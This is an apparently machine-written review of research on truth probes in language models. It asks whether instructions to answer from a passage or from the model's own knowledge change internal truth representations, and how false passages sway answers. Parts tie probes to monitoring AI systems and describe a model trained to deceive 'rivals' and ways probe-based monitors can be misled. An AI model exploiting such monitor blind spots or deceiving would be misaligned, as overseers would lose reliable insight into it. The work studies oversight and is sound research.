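# Instructions to answer from a passage or from world knowledge, and what they do to truth representations inside language models

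## Truth probes and passages that contradict what a model knows

A large language model, a neural network that predicts how a text continues, can draw on two sources when it answers a question. One is its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training and can state without a passage. The other is the prompt, which often includes a passage that a user or a search system supplied. The two usually agree. When they conflict, a user can add a source instruction, a line in the prompt that names the source to answer from.

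Take a prompt with the passage "Paris is in England" and the question "Where is Paris?". The user adds either "Only listen to the context" or "Ignore the context". The case comes from Minder, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, where the right answer is England under the first instruction and France under the second. A model can learn to give both. What happens inside it is harder to say. Researchers can often find a pattern in a model's internal activity that separates true statements from false ones, with "Paris is in France" on the true side. Does the instruction to use the passage move that sentence to the false side, or does it change only the answer? (There are also possibilities in between.)

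This matters most to people who hope to read a model's knowledge from its internals because they can't rely on its answers. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) explains that answers can be unreliable because developers train models to imitate human text or to produce text that human raters like, and neither goal is the same as truth. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) connects the same hope to overseeing systems that know more than their overseers, where nobody can check the answer directly. A monitor of this kind would have to work on prompts full of documents, some of them false, with instructions to defer to them. If the instruction changes the internal reading as well as the answer, the monitor will return the passage's "England" when someone needs the "France" that the model knows. *How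 Context Shapes Truth* (Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma, 2026) gives this worry some basis. It measured how a passage changes the internal difference between true and false answers, and found larger changes when the passage contradicted the model's parametric knowledge than when it agreed.

### Layers, token positions and activations

A model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model often used in this research, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026, *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*). The vector at one layer and one token position is called an activation. A prompt of 20 tokens produces 640 activations in this model, so anyone looking for truth in them has to choose which layers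 and token positions to examine.

Each layer adds something to the vector that reaches it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step (leaving out some rescaling) as:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ, a running sum that interpretability researchers call the residual stream. Most truth probes read from it. Attention moves information between token positions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each position separately and often retrieves stored facts. In these models, each position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so only the last position can gather information from the whole prompt (passage, instruction and question).

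Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, tested where a model stores information about whether a statement is true. They asked the model to label the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" as TRUE or FALSE, then ran the same prompt with "Toronto" in place of "Chicago", which made the statement true. They copied single activations from the second run into the first and checked whether the label shifted towards TRUE. In LLaMA-2-13B, it did for three groups of activations: those over the city's name, those over the statement's last word and full stop, and those at the very end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Marks and Tegmark interpreted the second group as a summary of the whole statement, including its truth, and trained their probes there. When they used activations from the last word instead of the full stop, the statements sometimes clustered by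 that word, so those ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false.

### Making a passage that conflicts

If a passage and a model's parametric knowledge give the same answer, nobody can tell which one the model used. Experiments therefore rely on conflict passages, whose answer to the question contradicts the model's parametric knowledge.

The older way to make a passage that contradicts what a model knows is to swap a name. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) start from a question and a passage that contains its answer. They replace every occurrence of the answer with another name, which becomes the correct answer according to the new passage. For example, a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917 becomes one about declaring war on Taiwan. When the new name was of the same kind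 as the old one and came from the same dataset, human graders found it a grammatical fit in 84% of cases, compared with 98% for the unaltered originals.

Replacing a name in a passage can leave clues to the original name in the surrounding text. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a sentence about Washington D.C. in which "London" replaces the city's name, so that London is described as the capital of the USA and home of the Washington Monument. A model that still answers "Washington D.C." may be relying on its memory or on those clues. Xie and colleagues therefore had ChatGPT write whole new passages in support of the false answer. One presents Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and mentions a government website, a royal palace and the city's museums. Such a passage is fluent but false, and much closer than a name swap to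 what a bad document in a real prompt would look like.

They also checked that the model's original answer was stable. They asked the question without a passage and collected the model's answer and supporting account. Then they gave that account back to the model as a passage, asked again, and dropped every question on which the answer changed. This removed between 0.7% and 16.6% of cases, depending on the model and dataset. Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, used a related method to build Fakepedia, a collection of model-written paragraphs about false facts. They started with facts for which the small model GPT2-XL ranked the true answer first, and derived 21,308 false versions from them. Minder and colleagues took many of their conflict passages from this collection.

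A model's firm answer can still be wrong. In one of the cases that Xie and colleagues kept, the model named Martin Ransohoff as producer of the film *The Cardinal*, and the passage written to contradict it correctly named Otto Preminger. A passage can therefore contradict a model's parametric knowledge and still be true, although most experiments choose well-known facts so that the contradicting passages are false.

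### World-true and passage-true

Each statement in these experiments needs two labels, one for whether it is correct in reality (world-true) and one for whether it is correct according to the passage (passage-true). Monea and colleagues make the same distinction between factual and grounded answers.

| Statement | World-true | Passage-true after "Paris is in France" | Passage-true after "Paris is in England" |
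|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | no |
| Paris is in England | no | no | yes |

With the accurate passage, the two labels match on both rows. A probe trained only on such cases gets the same training data whichever label the researcher intended, so its success can't show which one it learned. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this perfect aliasing and shows how badly it can mislead researchers. In the paper's game, the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. The true bit and the prescribed answer are therefore the same on ally trials and opposite on rival trials.

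Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0.5 means guessing, and 0 means a ranking that is exactly backwards. Jayabahu trained probes on ally trials and tested them on rival trials, using a version of Gemma-2-9B that had learned to deceive rivals every time. At the last layer, their average AUROC for the true bit was 0.006. Probes trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. They had about twice as many examples, and since the prompt states the bit outright, they may simply read a stored copy of it. Even so, their score shows that the activations still contained the bit, so the near-zero score was not evidence that it was missing.

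The same arithmetic applies to the table's conflict column, where every statement has opposite labels for passage truth and world truth. A probe's AUROC for one is therefore one minus its AUROC for the other, so a probe that scores 0.1 on world truth scores 0.9 on passage truth.

### How to build a truth probe

A truth probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activation for a statement and returns a score for how true the statement is. To build one, a researcher collects statements with known labels, such as "The city of Paris is in France", runs each through the model, and saves the activation at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then fits the probe on some of these activations and tests it on the rest, without changing the model. The probes relevant here are linear, meaning they multiply each number in the activation by a weight and add up the results. These weights form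 a vector called the truth direction. Three methods of finding it appear repeatedly in the literature.

**Difference of class means.** Average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

p(x) = σ(θᵀx)

Here x is an activation, μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the two averages, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Marks and Tegmark call this a mass-mean probe. For test statements of the same kind as the training statements, they use σ(θᵀΣ⁻¹x) instead, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class. Including Σ⁻¹ accounts for other features that overlap with truth.

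**Logistic regression.** This method searches for the weights that best predict the labels. In the version that Poulis and colleagues use, the researcher first subtracts the average training activation from each x to get x̃, and then fits w in:

p(y = 1 | x̃) = σ(wᵀx̃)

The label y is 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. The standard fit minimizes the average of −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)], which penalizes confident mistakes most. Marks and Tegmark point out that this fit can go wrong when the statements also differ in some feature unrelated to truth, and the model stores that feature along a direction that partly overlaps with the one for truth. Logistic regression then tilts w to cancel the overlap, so the probe may classify the training statements perfectly while pointing away from the direction the model uses for truth. In their experiments, the difference of means classified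 about as well as logistic regression, and pushing activations along the difference of means changed the model's output more.

**Contrast-consistent search.** Both methods so far need someone to supply the labels, which is awkward if the aim is to learn things that nobody can check. Burns and colleagues do without them. They write each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer: "Is Paris in France? Yes" gives the activation x⁺, and "Is Paris in France? No" gives x⁻. From each "Yes" activation they subtract the average of all the "Yes" activations, and they treat the "No" side in the same way, so that the probe can't just detect the final word. Then they fit p(x) = σ(θᵀx + b), where b is a constant, to make the sum of two terms small on average over all the pairs:

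consistency = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The consistency term is based on the rule that the probabilities of an answer and its negation should add up to 1. A probe that returns 0.5 for everything would satisfy this rule, so the confidence term pushes one probability in each pair towards 0. If p(x⁺) is 0.9 and p(x⁻) is 0.2, the consistency term is 0.01 and the confidence term is 0.04. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which is 0.85 here.

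Across five models and ten datasets, the method reached an average accuracy of 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for any lean towards one option, and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Burns and colleagues also tested the method under misleading prompts. The method can't determine which end of its direction means "true", so they used whichever reading scored better in their evaluation.

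Conflict passages pose a deeper problem, because what is true according to the passage obeys the rules of negation just as well as what is true in the world. If the passage puts Paris in England, then "Yes, Paris is in France" and "No, it isn't" still have opposite values according to the passage, and a probe that tracked the passage could satisfy both terms perfectly. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, find a similar concern throughout earlier criticism of truth probes. A probe may pick up how widely people hold a belief, or what a person mentioned in the text would think, since either can correlate with truth in the training data.

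### Reading information out and using it

To test whether a probe could create the separation it finds between true and false statements, Bao and colleagues replaced Llama-3.1-8B's trained weights with random ones. Four types of probe trained on the resulting activations scored AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.58 on statements about animals, while all four scored 1.0 with the trained weights. So the separation came from the model's training, at least for these simple statements. It isn't equally good in every model. When they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on versions with "not", the probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B but worked on all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

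These probing results don't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. As Barez and colleagues explain, an activation can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with the property of interest. To show that the model uses the information, a researcher has to change the activation along the truth direction and see whether the output changes. Marks and Tegmark did this for plain factual statements and could make a model treat false statements as true. That result may not hold for prompts that contain a passage and an instruction.

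A probe's failure to find information is only weak evidence that the model lacks it. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that the information may still be there in a form that suits the model's later layers. If a probe still scores "Paris is in France" above "Paris is in England" while the model, as instructed, answers "England", then information favouring France is still readable at that layer. But the probe's scores don't show whether that information plays any part in producing the answer.

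## What it means for an instruction to change a truth representation

When an instruction changes a model's answer, an unchanged probe score suggests that only the answer changed, and a reversed score suggests that the model now represents something else as true. Neither conclusion is safe, because at least four different things can happen between an instruction and a probe score:

- **Answer only.** The activations separate true from false as before, and the model uses them differently when it forms its answer.
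- **Moved statements.** The truth direction stays where it was, but statements change places along it, so "Paris is in England" ends up on the true side.
- **New direction.** The model still separates true from false, but along a direction that the old probe doesn't follow.
- **Mistaken probe.** The probe never read truth. It read something that went with truth in its training data, such as the answer the model was supposed to give.

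Someone building a monitor would respond differently to each case. If truth has a new direction, a newly trained probe can recover world truth. If the probe was mistaken, it needs better training data. If statements have moved and no other trace of world truth remains at that layer, no probe there can recover it.

### A toy model

Real activations contain thousands of numbers, but an invented model with three is enough to show how the cases differ. Let the activation for a statement be

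x = (t, p, 0)

where t is +1 if the statement is world-true and −1 if it is world-false, and p is +1 or −1 in the same way for passage truth. The third number is unused for now. A probe with the direction w = (1, 0, 0) returns w·x = t, so it reads world truth perfectly. After the conflict passage "Paris is in England", the statement "Paris is in France" has the activation (1, −1, 0) and scores 1, while "Paris is in England" has (−1, 1, 0) and scores −1. Assume that a researcher trained this probe under the instruction to answer from the model's own knowledge. The user then switches to the instruction to answer from the passage.

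If only the answer changes, both activations stay as they were. The probe still scores 1 and −1, and its AUROC for world truth is still 1. The answer differs because later layers take it from the second number instead of the first. But the activation at the last layer and last token position must change, because the model computes its answer from it. "Answer only" can therefore describe only an earlier layer or position. An instruction that comes after a statement can't affect the activations over that statement, because no position receives information from later ones, so a probe of those activations will show no change whatever the model does next.

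If statements move, the instruction replaces t, the first number, with p, and the activation becomes (p, p, 0). "Paris is in France" now scores −1 and "Paris is in England" scores 1, so the AUROC for world truth on conflict passages falls from 1 to 0. When the passage agrees with the world, t and p are equal and nothing changes. A real model might still keep a copy of t elsewhere.

If truth moves to a new direction, the activation becomes (0, p, t). The old probe scores every statement 0, so every pair is tied and its AUROC is 0.5, even though world truth is fully present in the third number. A probe trained under the new instruction learns (0, 0, 1), which is at right angles to the old probe, and separates true statements from false ones perfectly.

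Training a probe only on agreeing passages can make it mistaken. In those passages t always equals p, so the activations are (1, 1, 0) for true statements and (−1, −1, 0) for false ones. The directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) all classify them perfectly. A probe built from the difference of class means, (2, 2, 0), points along (1, 1, 0) and returns t + p, which is 2 or −2 on agreeing passages and 0 on every conflict statement. The first number still encodes world truth, and no instruction has changed it.

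Adding conflict passages to the training data doesn't remove every mistake of this kind. Suppose the third number holds the answer the instruction calls for. Under the own-knowledge instruction, it equals t for every statement, whatever the passage, so a probe may learn (0, 0, 1) and look perfect. Under the passage instruction, the third number becomes p, and the probe's AUROC on conflict passages drops to 0. The score is the same as when statements move, even though t hasn't changed.

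Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into this ambiguity in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a probe on yes-or-no science questions, then told Gemma 3, an open model from Google, that it was "opposite day" and that it should answer everything with the opposite of the truth. After a few examples, false answers scored higher than true ones. The statements may have moved along a truth direction, or, as Lampinen and colleagues point out, the probe may have read something closer to which behaviour the model treats as correct, which matches the truth when there is no such instruction. For their later experiments they trained on ordinary and opposite-day prompts together, so that a direction that only followed the expected answer would fail in training.

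### Transfer tests

The most direct measure is a transfer test: train a probe under one instruction, freeze it, and compute its AUROC under another. A high score shows that the old direction still ranks statements correctly, but a low score doesn't show why it fails. In the toy model, an AUROC of 0.5 on conflict passages can occur because the truth direction changed or because the probe's direction was wrong from the start.

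Even if a probe fails to transfer between two settings, another direction may still work in both. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on several kinds of truth, including empirical facts, logic and fiction. These probes scored only about 0.55 on answers that a model had changed to please a user, but a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. This result also calls for some caution, because a joint probe can succeed by adding two separate directions. In the toy model, the direction (1, 0, 1) returns t for both (t, p, 0) and (0, p, t), although truth is in the first number in one case and the third in the other.

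The results also depend on whether the researcher freezes the probe or retrains it for each prompt. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 different system prompts for the secret-bit game and trained a new probe for each, using only trials on which the model should be truthful. On trials that called for a false answer, these probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the representation. A single probe, trained on a reference prompt and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. On one prompt, both the new probe and the frozen probe were perfect on truthful trials, but on trials that called for a false answer the new probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. The prompt had barely disturbed the frozen direction, and retraining had found a different one. Frozen probes can also do worse than retrained ones. When one version of Gemma-2-9B had to work out the bit from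 a comparison instead of reading it in the prompt, a frozen probe fell to 0.282, while retrained probes reached 1.000.

### Shifted scores and margins

AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks statements, so any change that preserves their order doesn't affect it, as Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) note in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. This is useful because a prompt can shift all the scores together. Suppose an instruction subtracts 3 from the first number of every toy activation. True statements now score −2 and false ones −4. A probe that classifies scores above 0 as true will now classify every statement as false, and its accuracy on a balanced set drops to 50%. The AUROC is still 1, and a retrained probe would have the same direction and differ only in its threshold.

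Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, found such a shift when they applied a probe trained on plain text to statements in a chat format. The scores moved as a whole, but true statements still ranked above false ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 in Llama 3.3 70B and 0.99 in Qwen 3 8B. To compare scores across conditions, they put them on a common scale:

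calibrated score = (s − m₋) / (m₊ − m₋)

Here s is the raw score, and m₋ and m₊ are the mean scores of known false and known true statements. A typical false statement gets 0 and a typical true one gets 1. In the toy example, −4 becomes 0 and −2 becomes 1, so the shift disappears.

After calibration, the change in a group of statements' mean score measures how far the group has moved towards the true or false side. It doesn't show the cause, since a prompt could raise the score of any statement on its topic. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore compared false statements that a historical figure would have believed with false statements on the same topics that the figure would have rejected.

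The margin removes common shifts by subtraction. Lampinen and colleagues define it as

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where φ is the probe's score for question q with the true answer a⁺ or the false answer a⁻, and the sum runs over all the questions. If statements move as in the toy model, the margin for the Paris question goes from 1 − (−1) = 2 to −1 − 1 = −2.

The margin can also reveal a partial change that AUROC misses. Suppose an instruction adds 0.8p to the first number instead of replacing it. On conflict passages the scores shrink to 0.2 and −0.2, so the margin falls from 2 to 0.4, but the AUROC stays at 1. However, summing the margin over questions can hide differences between them. If three questions have margins of 1, 1 and −5, the total is −3, although two of the three pairs are still in the right order. A negative margin is also ambiguous in the same way as an AUROC of 0,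 because a mistaken probe can produce either.

### Angles between directions

To test for a new direction, it seems natural to train one probe under each instruction and measure the angle between them. The usual measure is the cosine:

cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine between two probes is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero, so a cosine of 0.2 is much larger than expected by chance.

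But two probes can transfer perfectly despite a low cosine. Take the toy activations (t, p, 0) and the probes u = (1, 0, 3) and v = (1, 0, −3). Their cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they point in largely opposite directions. Yet both return t for every statement, because the third number in the activations is always 0. Real activations also vary mostly along a small share of their dimensions. In Llama 3.3 70B, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues estimated fewer than 200 effective dimensions out of 8,192. They found cosines near zero for most pairs of truth datasets, including one pair with a transfer AUROC of 0.99 and another with 0.60.

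A probe's weights can also change for reasons unrelated to the instruction. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) excludes logistic regression from its main analysis because the probe's direction depends on an arbitrary choice of how strongly to penalize large weights. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), which studies task solving rather than truth, trained each of 150 probes five times on overlapping parts of the same data and compared the two least similar versions. Their median cosine was 0.82 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.84 in Qwen 2.5 7B, compared with 0.99 for differences of class means. A cosine of 0.8 between probes trained under two different instructions could therefore result from the change in training sample alone.

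The Mahalanobis cosine deals with the unused dimensions by weighting each according to how much the data vary along it:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / (√(uᵀΣu) √(vᵀΣv))

Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test setting. If all four combinations of t and p are equally common, the toy activations are uncorrelated and have variances of 1, 1 and 0. The cosine then changes from −0.8 to 1, as it should for two probes that give identical scores.

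Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, explain why this measure follows transfer so closely. Let s be the distance between a frozen probe's mean scores for true and false statements in the test setting, divided by the typical spread within each class. If the scores in each class follow a bell curve and the classes are equal in size, then

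AUROC = Φ(s/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the two classes are also far apart along the best available direction, the Mahalanobis cosine between the frozen probe and that direction approaches

s / √(4 + s²)

Both formulas give S-shaped curves in s, and their bends nearly cancel when one is plotted against the other, leaving almost a straight line. At s = 0 the AUROC is 0.5 and the cosine is 0, and at s = 2 they are about 0.92 and 0.71. In tests on three models and 24 datasets, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in transfer AUROC in every condition. A linear fit on the ordinary cosine explained as little as 6%.

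The Mahalanobis cosine needs labelled data from the test setting, and its fit to transfer AUROC is worse for differences of class means (79%) or when one class is much larger than the other. More importantly for instructions, it predicts transfer AUROC almost perfectly, so it adds little independent evidence beyond the AUROC itself. It also measures agreement with the reference probe even if that probe is wrong.

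Adarsh and colleagues measure an angle without training a probe. For each statement, they record the activation just before the model produces a true completion and subtract the one just before a false completion. They do this with and without a passage, which gives two vectors, v_c and v_nc. The angle between them is the change in direction, and ‖v_c‖²/‖v_nc‖² is greater than 1 if the passage pushed the true and false cases further apart.

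In the toy model, this angle can grow without any change to world truth. With no passage, p is 0 and the difference between the France and England statements is (2, 0, 0). After the conflict passage, it is (2, −2, 0). The two vectors are 45 degrees apart and the squared length has doubled, but the first number, which represents world truth, is the same in both. The passage has added passage truth, but we can't tell this from a rotation by looking at the angle alone. Adarsh and colleagues also checked whether their two quantities tracked changes in the model's output probabilities, and found that the quantities did in some models and datasets but not consistently.

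None of these measures shows that the model uses the information a probe can read. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama-3.1-8B along several truth directions and measured how strongly the model preferred correct answers. The direction that worked across all their datasets slightly weakened this preference, while most directions specific to one dataset slightly strengthened it.

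### Why conflict passages are not enough

An instruction to use the passage matters most when the passage is wrong, but testing only conflict passages can mislead, because t = −p for every statement in them. In the toy model, if statements move, their activations on these passages are (p, p, 0) and contain no world truth. A researcher who retrains a probe on them with labels for world truth will still get a perfect AUROC, because the probe learns (−1, −1, 0), which is passage truth with its sign flipped. The cosine between this direction and the old one is −0.71, an angle of 135 degrees. The researcher would conclude that world truth had survived and turned to a new direction, when the instruction had erased it and moved statements along the old one.

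Agreeing passages prevent this. With equal numbers of agreeing and conflicting passages, each value of t occurs equally often with each value of p, so no probe on (p, p, 0) can score above 0.5. Agreeing passages also rule out a subtler shortcut. A model might represent whether a passage fits its world knowledge with a feature c that is +1 for agreement and −1 for conflict. World truth is then t = p × c, and no weighted sum of p and c can rank statements by t. Jayabahu uses the same argument to show that a probe for the secret bit wasn't just combining the prescribed answer with the listener's role.

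Mallen and colleagues built a similar contrast into their models by training them on 12 tasks to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to make a systematic error when it named Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high. A sum that is wrong in some other way is false for both characters, so Bob's labels are not simply the opposite of the truth. The researchers trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's, counting only the cases where the two characters' labels disagreed. In these cases, an AUROC of 1 means that the probe's output matches the truth, and 0 means that it matches Bob's labels.

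### The full design

To distinguish the four possibilities, an experiment needs three source instructions: answer from the passage, answer from the model's own knowledge, and give the answer from each. It pairs every instruction with both agreeing and conflicting passages, gives every statement both labels, and balances true and false statements in each combination. The instruction comes before the statement so it can affect the model's activations on the statement.

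At each layer, the researcher trains a world-truth probe under the own-knowledge instruction and tests it, frozen, under the passage instruction. The researcher then trains a new probe under the passage instruction, on both kinds of passage, and tests it back under the own-knowledge instruction. The toy model predicts these AUROCs for world truth:

| Possibility | Old probe, agreeing passages | Old probe, conflict passages | New probe | New probe, tested back |
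|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moved statements | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing to test |
| New direction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Mistaken probe, trained on agreeing passages only | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mistaken probe, reads the prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The old probe's scores can't show whether the statements moved or the probe reads the prescribed answer, since both cases give 1 and 0. The new probe can distinguish them, because it finds world truth only if the instruction hasn't erased it. Testing the new probe under the old instruction then shows whether it found truth in its original place or a new one. The probe trained on agreeing passages scores 0.5 on conflict passages even under the own-knowledge instruction, so the switch of instruction can't be the cause of that score.

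Mixtures are also possible. If the activation becomes (p, p, t), passage truth has replaced world truth along the old direction, and world truth has moved to a new one. The row would then be 1, 0, 1 and 0.5, which matches none of the others.

The instruction to give both answers provides a further check, because it makes "France" and "England" equally correct responses to a conflict question. A probe that tracks the prescribed answer should score them about the same, while one that tracks world truth should still score "France" higher.

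Testing every layer matters because the result may change with depth. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for plain statements about cities, then tested them on the same statements negated with "not". In layers 4 to 10 the AUROC was close to 0, meaning the probes ranked the negated statements almost exactly backwards. By the middle layers, the same kind of probe ranked them well.

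An instruction also makes the prompt longer, so the comparison needs a control prompt with similar extra text that names no source. Poulis and colleagues used two control prompts to check that the added tokens didn't cause their results. The researcher also has to confirm that the model followed the instruction. Adarsh and colleagues did this by keeping only statements on which the model complied with all four of their prompts. If a model ignores the instruction and still answers "France", an unchanged probe score isn't evidence that truth representations withstand instructions.

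## How source instructions change the answers models give

A source instruction changes many of a model's answers, but rarely all of them. The number depends on the instruction's wording, the passage and how well the model knows the fact. These rates also matter for probing, because researchers can learn little from a probe score about an instruction that the model ignored.

### The wordings in use

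Researchers phrase source instructions in many ways, but most instructions fit one of the six types below. The examples come from *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026), *Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) and *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026). The last column shows which answer each instruction calls for when the passage places Paris in England but the model has learned that it is in France.

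| Instruction | Example | Answer called for |
|---|---|---|
| Passage only | "Based ONLY on the following document, answer the question" | England |
| Own knowledge only | "Use your own knowledge, not the document" | France |
| Both sources, passage first | "Prefer the context over your own knowledge when they conflict" | England |
| Both sources, own knowledge first | "Your own knowledge takes precedence over the provided context" | France |
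| Check the passage first | "First verify whether the provided context is sufficient and trustworthy" | England, or no answer if the passage fails the check |
| Combine both sources | "combine your own knowledge along with the knowledge provided by the source" | England and France |

Many of these prompts do more than name a source. Jeripity Venkata's own-knowledge prompt also warns that the document may contain errors. The checking prompt from Lai and Huang goes on to make the passage "the primary basis for your decision", so it gives the passage priority as well. (Prompts that ask what somebody believes are a separate kind, because they call for a report of an opinion.)

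Even rewording an instruction can change a model's answers. In *MemToC*, Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues (2026) presented false information as the output of a software tool instead of in a passage. How often a model kept its own correct answer varied by 7 to 15 percentage points across three wordings of the same instructions. When they removed a sentence that said only that the model couldn't call the tool again, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct followed correct tool outputs 9.3 points less often.

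### Checking a passage and giving it priority

Lai and Huang tested whether telling a model to check a passage keeps false passages from misleading it. They used six models and 3,629 questions about news events. For each question, another model wrote three passages in the style of a news report: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a particular false answer, and one leaving the question open. Every prompt used the same three passages, so a difference between prompts can't come from one false story being more convincing than another. They also asked each question without a passage, to see which ones the models could already answer correctly.

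The main comparison is between two prompts, Baseline and Verify. Under Baseline, the model may use both the passage and its own knowledge and, if they disagree, should "provide the answer you believe is correct". This already favours the model's own knowledge, so Baseline is not neutral. Under Verify, the model should check whether the passage is relevant, consistent and sufficient, abstain if it isn't, and otherwise answer mainly from the passage.

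The table below covers 1,827 questions about events before the models' knowledge cutoffs (the dates their training data end). The first two columns of numbers show how often, in percent, a model gave the planted false answer after a false passage. The last two show the change from Baseline to Verify, in percentage points, first for questions the model could answer without a passage and then for those it couldn't.

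| Model | Baseline | Verify | Change, known | Change, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9 | 87.0 | +60.4 | +41.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7 | 74.8 | +37.3 | +13.9 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82.1 | 91.6 | +14.9 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 79.9 | 86.8 | +16.4 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8 | 86.8 | +12.3 | −0.9 |

All five models gave the false answer more often under Verify, the prompt that included a check, than under Baseline. One question was whom Joe Biden picked to lead the US health department in December 2020. o4-mini correctly named Xavier Becerra without a passage and under Baseline with a false passage, but it named Julian Castro under Verify with the same false passage. The check may have done little because a fluent false passage can still be relevant, consistent and sufficient.

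The increase in false answers was larger on questions the models could answer on their own, so a large part of it came from replacing correct answers. GPT-5.1 switched to the false answer on 599 questions, 552 of which it had answered correctly under Baseline. The three models at the bottom of the table barely changed their answers to unknown questions, but they were already giving the false answer to more than 90% of them under Baseline.

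Verify also reduced accuracy when the passage was true. GPT-5.1's fell from 92.3% to 62.5%, nearly always because it abstained. On 186 questions, it had answered correctly with either passage under Baseline, but under Verify it accepted the false passage and abstained on the true one. Some of these abstentions may have been reasonable, since a passage can contain the right answer without supporting it, as Lai and Huang note.

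To separate the effect of asking for a check from the effect of giving the passage priority, they added a prompt called Passage-first, which gives the passage priority without asking for a check. They ran it on 902 questions about events between December 2025 and April 2026. In all five models tested, Passage-first produced more false answers than Baseline, and Verify produced fewer than Passage-first. For o4-mini, the rates of false answers were 82.3% under Baseline, 97.3% under Passage-first and 95.6% under Verify. For Llama 4 Maverick, they were 90.7%, 96.7% and 79.2%, so the check lowered the rate by more than the priority raised it.

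This comparison shows the direction of the two effects better than their size. The events came after the models' cutoffs, and the models could answer only 1.3% to 10.0% of questions of this kind from memory, so few of the false passages contradicted an answer they had learned. The prompts also differ in other ways. When the passage is insufficient, for example, Passage-first tells the model to use its own knowledge, while Verify tells it to abstain. These results don't show how much of o4-mini's 53-point increase on older events came from the check and how much came from the priority.

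A further prompt, Adversarial-Aware, recovered most of the displaced answers. It warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and says that the model's own knowledge takes precedence. On the older events, it restored 546 of the 552 correct answers that GPT-5.1 had replaced with the false answer under Verify, and 611 of o4-mini's 707. The other three models recovered between 82.5% and 94.7%. Accuracy on true passages stayed within one point of Baseline. The models could evidently still produce the right answer with the false passage in the prompt. But each prompt is a separate run, so the recovery doesn't show that the right answer was present in the activations while the model was giving the false one under Verify.

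Even with Adversarial-Aware, the models gave the planted false answer to many questions they could answer correctly on their own. GPT-5.1 did so 12.9% of the time, Llama 4 Maverick 47.8% and GPT-4.1-mini 53.5%.

### Telling a model to use only one source

Sun and colleagues tested stricter instructions, which rule out one source. They first found each model's own answer by asking it to accept or reject candidate answers under several phrasings, and kept only the questions on which it was consistent. Then they gave it a passage that agreed with its answer, contradicted it plausibly, or contradicted it implausibly. One plausible passage says the main occupations in the village of Kodimunai are IT, medicine and similar work, when the model's answer was fishing. An implausible one says the US Navy began using a certain torpedo in 1752. The model had to write an explanation and choose from four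 options.

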